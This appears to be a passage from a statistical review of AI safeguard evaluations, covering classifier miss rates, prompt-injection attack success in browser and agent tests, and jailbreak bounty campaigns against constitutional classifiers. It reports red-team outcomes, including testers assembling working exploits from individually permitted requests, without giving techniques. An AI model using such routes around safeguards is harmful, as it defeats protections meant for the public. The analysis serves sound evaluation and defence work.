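Only the first row measures a classifier's miss rate directly. The others count failures of the model alone or of the model and its safeguards together. For the first row, Anthropic measured recall, the share of harmful examples that the classifiers flagged, which is one minus the miss rate. It reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate this evaluation" but doesn't give the number of examples in the text. A perfect score would give an upper bound on the miss rate of 5.8 percent with 50 examples and 0.1 percent with 3,000.

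Percentages without counts also spread easily. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats Anthropic's earlier "in over 99% of cases" in its summary, where the figure looks like a measured rate with known precision.

The margin for the election requests matches the Wald interval for one failure in 300, which is too narrow. A reader who trusted it would wrongly conclude that the failure rate was below 1 percent. In the chat product, the model had no failures on the 300 requests, and Anthropic gave no margin. The card's tables of responses to harmful requests likewise include a margin for every score except 0 and 100 percent, where the Wald formula gives a margin of zero.

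The missing margin of error matters most in small tests. An earlier model, Fable 5, scored 100 percent in the chat product on long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The margins for other scores on this test suggest it included about 50 conversations. If so, the upper bound on Fable 5's failure rate was 5.8 percent.

Some margins are also hard to interpret. On harmful requests in seven languages, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67 percent of the time, with a margin of 0.73 points. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34 percent, with a margin of 0.16 points. If these are ordinary 95 percent margins for independent responses, they imply about 3,600 responses for Fable 5.1 and 53,000 for Opus 5. Anthropic may have sampled far fewer responses from Fable 5.1 or calculated its margin differently, but readers can't tell which without the number of responses.

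Anthropic first used the 300 election requests for Claude Opus 4.7 and has reused them for later models. Reuse makes models easier to compare, but it weakens a claim about new requests if developers have learned from earlier failures. Collecting new cases for each model is expensive because models come out so often. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two more models in November.

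### Attempts and scenarios

In the browser test, Anthropic ran ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios with its strongest safeguards on, and no attack succeeded. The upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.27 percent if each attempt counts as a trial and 2.69 percent if each scenario does.

The card also has enough data to estimate how strongly attempts in the same scenario were correlated. With the safeguards off, 29 attempts succeeded, all in ten scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, 29 successes would have been spread over about 26 scenarios. Fitting the beta-binomial model to these counts gives a correlation of about 0.39. If the correlation is the same with the safeguards on, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt is about 0.75 percent, nearly three times the figure for independent attempts. This is a substantial assumption, since the safeguards may change which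 attacks work. The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test, which Anthropic developed against an older model.

In the computer-use test, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded once in each of two scenarios. The upper bound on its success rate is 0.22 percent per attempt, but the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios it could break within 200 attempts is 38.5 percent. A company worried about a persistent attacker needs the second figure, which cannot be low with only 14 scenarios.

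In this test, five of 2,800 attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, compared with two against Fable 5.1. Anthropic said this difference was indistinguishable from noise. If the two models were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, two or fewer of the seven successes would be against Fable 5.1 23 percent of the time.

For coding agents, Gray Swan also built a stronger attacker and ran it on the same 40 scenarios as the old one. With detectors for hidden instructions turned on, the new attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 12.8 percent of attempts, compared with 2.05 percent for the old one. It succeeded in 36 scenarios, compared with 18 for the old attacker. A larger test with the old attacker would have measured the 2.05 percent rate more precisely but would not have revealed the higher rate.

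These automated tests used a fixed number of attempts per scenario, so optional stopping is not a concern. For human testing, the card reports how much was done but not the rule for deciding when to stop. The company Trajectory Labs, for example, spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests.

### What counts as a failure

Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed every individual request in them. Four of the sessions nevertheless ended with a working exploit, which the testers completed with help from a less capable model. The number of failures is zero if a failure means answering a forbidden request, four if it means contributing to a working exploit, and 11 if it means any candidate break.

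Anthropic can reasonably argue for zero misses, because a miss rate doesn't count cases where the classifier followed its policy. But the policy may still let people assemble something harmful from permitted pieces, so someone deciding whether the system is safe would want to know about the four exploits. Agreeing on a definition of failure before the test would have settled which of the three numbers applies.

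Another company, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts without producing anything that could serve as a weapon. If these were independent cases from a stated population, the upper bound would be 0.045 percent. If the testers adapted their prompts to earlier answers, the campaign is closer to a single trial, with an upper bound of 95 percent. Anthropic says the prompts were a mixture of automated and manual, so neither figure fits well.

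### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced an earlier version of Anthropic's classifier system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. Nobody submitted a method that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

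Based on usage logs, the participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval of 3,242 to 7,417. This interval reflects uncertainty about the effort, not about the chance of failure. If discoveries happen at a constant hourly rate, finding none in 4,720 hours gives a 95 percent upper bound of about one per 1,580 hours, or one per 1,080 hours at the lower end of the effort estimate. If each invited person counts as one independent trial, the upper bound on the chance that such a person succeeds is 0.74 percent, but it would be higher if some of them never took part.

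In a second test, a model protected by newer classifiers refused over 95 percent of attacks that the researchers had kept out of training, compared with 14 percent without classifiers. If nearly 5 percent of the attacks succeeded, more test cases would not have certified a 1 percent target. The newer classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic, while the prototype in the human test had refused far more. The clean result from the human test and the small increase in refusals come from different systems, so a reader can't combine them.

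### Four red-team campaigns

Cunningham and colleagues compared four classifier systems in paid red-team campaigns. They counted a serious weakness whenever one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions. They divided the number of weaknesses by the number of queries because the campaigns differed in size.

The table adds exact Poisson intervals. The Poisson distribution describes how many times a rare event happens given very many independent chances, and its exact interval works like Clopper and Pearson's.

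| System | Serious weaknesses | Queries | Weaknesses per million queries | Exact 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Single classifier for requests and answers | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals include the rates from 10.0 to 20.5 per million. Two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so a direct test of the difference is still necessary.

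The previous generation and the single classifier had 15 weaknesses between them. The single classifier received 226,000 of their combined 921,000 queries, or 24.5 percent. If both systems were equally weak, each weakness would have a 24.5 percent chance of being in the single classifier. The chance that it would have two or fewer of the 15 is 25 percent, so the difference could easily be luck.

The same calculation gives 11 percent for the two-stage system and 15 percent for the production system, each compared with the previous generation. The production system's figure would have fallen below 5 percent if the campaign had found the same single weakness in about 293,000 queries instead of 198,000. There is no real evidence that the production system is better than the two-stage system it replaced, because two equally weak systems would produce a result at least this favourable to the production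 system 51 percent of the time.

The three newer systems together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. The one-sided p-value for this difference is 4.5 percent. This is some evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but it is weaker than it looks because the decision to combine the three systems came after the results.

### Why the red-team counts are even less certain

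All these calculations treat the queries as independent, but red-teamers build an attack over many queries and learn from each answer. One person may also turn a single idea into several successful attacks. If the previous generation's 13 weaknesses came from only four separate ideas, comparing those four with the production system's one would give a p-value of 69 percent. Readers could better judge how independent the weaknesses are if they knew how many participants found one and how many each of them found.

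The query count also depends partly on the classifier being tested. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whom the classifiers had refused more than 5 percent of the time, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. But a weaker classifier refuses fewer attacks, so this threshold may also exclude some genuine red-teamers. That would lower the query count and make the weakness rate look higher. Counting queries from everyone who submitted at least one attack on a forbidden question would avoid this problem.

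The rules also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The practice questions and higher top reward probably helped participants find weaknesses, but the lower pay for partial success may have discouraged them from submitting attacks that worked on only six or seven questions. The new questions could have been easier or harder than the ones they replaced.

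The classifiers also protected different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first campaign to Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difference in models matters little for the first two campaigns, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. A fairer comparison would run the old and new systems at the same time and randomly assign participants to them. When Anthropic changed the set of tasks in an automated test for the Fable 5.1 card, it similarly reran the older models on the new set.

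Cunningham and colleagues also reported that the production system's only serious weakness took 30 hours to find, the highest minimum discovery time of any system. But the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be lower than a single time, even if the systems are equally hard to break. If discovery times followed the same exponential distribution, the shortest of 13 would average one thirteenth of the overall mean. Discovery times also leave out everyone who tried and failed. Using all 1,736 hours spent on the production system, one discovery gives a 95 percent upper bound on the discovery rate of about one per 366 hours.

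Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The programme's result therefore did not extend to more skilled attackers.

### Thresholds without a target miss rate

Cunningham and colleagues chose their main thresholds by the refusal rate on ordinary conversations. In the two-stage system, they set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the "vast majority" of harmful examples from earlier internal red-teaming. They gave neither the exact share flagged nor a target miss rate for the whole system. Their method is a sensible way to compare designs at the same refusal rate, but it does not limit the miss rate.

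The test set of about 7,000 red-team exchanges could have been used to estimate a miss rate for known attacks. The exchanges came from people with none in the training data, which guards against overlap better than holding out individual exchanges. The best probe, a small classifier that uses the protected model's internal signals, missed about 1.4 percent of attacks. If all 7,000 exchanges were independent, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 1.65 percent. The true uncertainty is greater because each person contributed many exchanges.

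The weights in each two-classifier combination were chosen to minimise the attack success rate on this same test set, so the reported rates for the combinations are somewhat too low. The bias is probably small, because only one number was adjusted and equal weights did almost as well for the best combination.

### Kaur's review of tests and documents

Kaur examined eight widely used test suites and nine documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta described their models. The nine documents gave an exact numerator and denominator for only one harm rate, and none described how strongly the test cases were correlated.

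The finding is probably too harsh a description of current practice. The newest of the nine documents dates from May 2025, and the Fable 5.1 card gives exact counts for several attacks. Readers can also sometimes work out a missing numerator, since 99.67 percent of 300 can only mean 299. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the details separately. Many of the documents' results are also used to compare models or find problems, and a developer who never claimed to certify a 1 percent target can't be faulted for not doing so. However, the complaint about correlation still applies to the Fable 5.1 card, which describes its groups of test cases but gives no correlation or effective sample size.

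Seven of the eight test suites have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1 percent target. The exception is XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts and is meant to measure false alarms, not the rate of harmful answers. The largest suite, with 2,100 items, is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. Kaur acknowledges both differences but includes the suites because developers cite them to support similar claims.

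In another respect, the review is too lenient, because it treats prompts as independent. If prompts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the requirement rises to 430 prompts. AdvBench (520 prompts) would still be large enough, but HarmBench (400) and StrongREJECT (313) would not. All the suites are also public, so developers may have trained or tuned their systems on them. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep private test sets and control access to them.

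Kaur also finds that developers sometimes claim less than their results support. A run on AdvBench with no failures would justify a stronger claim about a harm rate of 1 percent than any Kaur finds in current system cards.

Kaur attributes these gaps partly to a lack of field-wide standards. The evaluation programmes of the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit evaluator METR, along with Anthropic's safety policy, focus more on whether safeguards withstand new kinds of attack than on whether tests have enough cases or represent real use.

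### What a report should include

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries, including the trial unit, the exact counts, the number of answers per prompt and a bound adjusted for correlation. Another entry is the strength of evidence the decision requires, which depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks a harm rate of 1 percent is as likely as 0.5 percent, and considers approving the worse system a hundred times as bad as delaying the better one. The regulator should approve only after 915 clean cases, about three times the 299 needed to limit the chance of false certification to 5 percent.

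Kaur's template has no entries for the stopping rule, earlier use of the test cases or the accuracy of the labels. For a safety classifier, it also needs entries for the classifier's exact version, the blocking threshold and the false-alarm rate at that threshold. A developer who only wants to bound one miss rate doesn't need the entries for comparing two hypotheses or detecting a difference between models.

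The model statement below gives the details needed for the running example. Finding the harmful requests would usually take the most work. If one request in a thousand is harmful, reviewers have to read about 628,000 requests to find 628 harmful ones. They can't read only the requests the classifier flagged, because that would leave out its misses.

If the classifier misses three cases instead of one, the developer should publish the same statement with an upper bound of 1.23 percent and say that the test did not meet the target.

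> Version 3 of our classifier, with a blocking threshold of 0.62, misses fewer than 1 percent of the English-language requests for help with fraud that users sent to our assistant from July to September 2026, at 95 percent confidence. Before the test, we decided to use 628 of these requests and allow at most two misses. Two reviewers read that period's traffic in random order until they had found 628, and they agreed on every label before we ran the classifier. Nobody had used these requests to train, tune or choose a classifier, and this was our first attempt to certify any version. We ran the classifier on all 628 requests and it missed 1, or 0.16 percent, which gives an exact one-sided upper bound of 0.75 percent. At the same threshold, it blocked 42 of 10,000 randomly chosen harmless requests, or 0.42 percent, with an upper bound of 0.54 percent. The result does not cover other harms,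 other languages, later changes in traffic or attackers who adapt their requests to the classifier.
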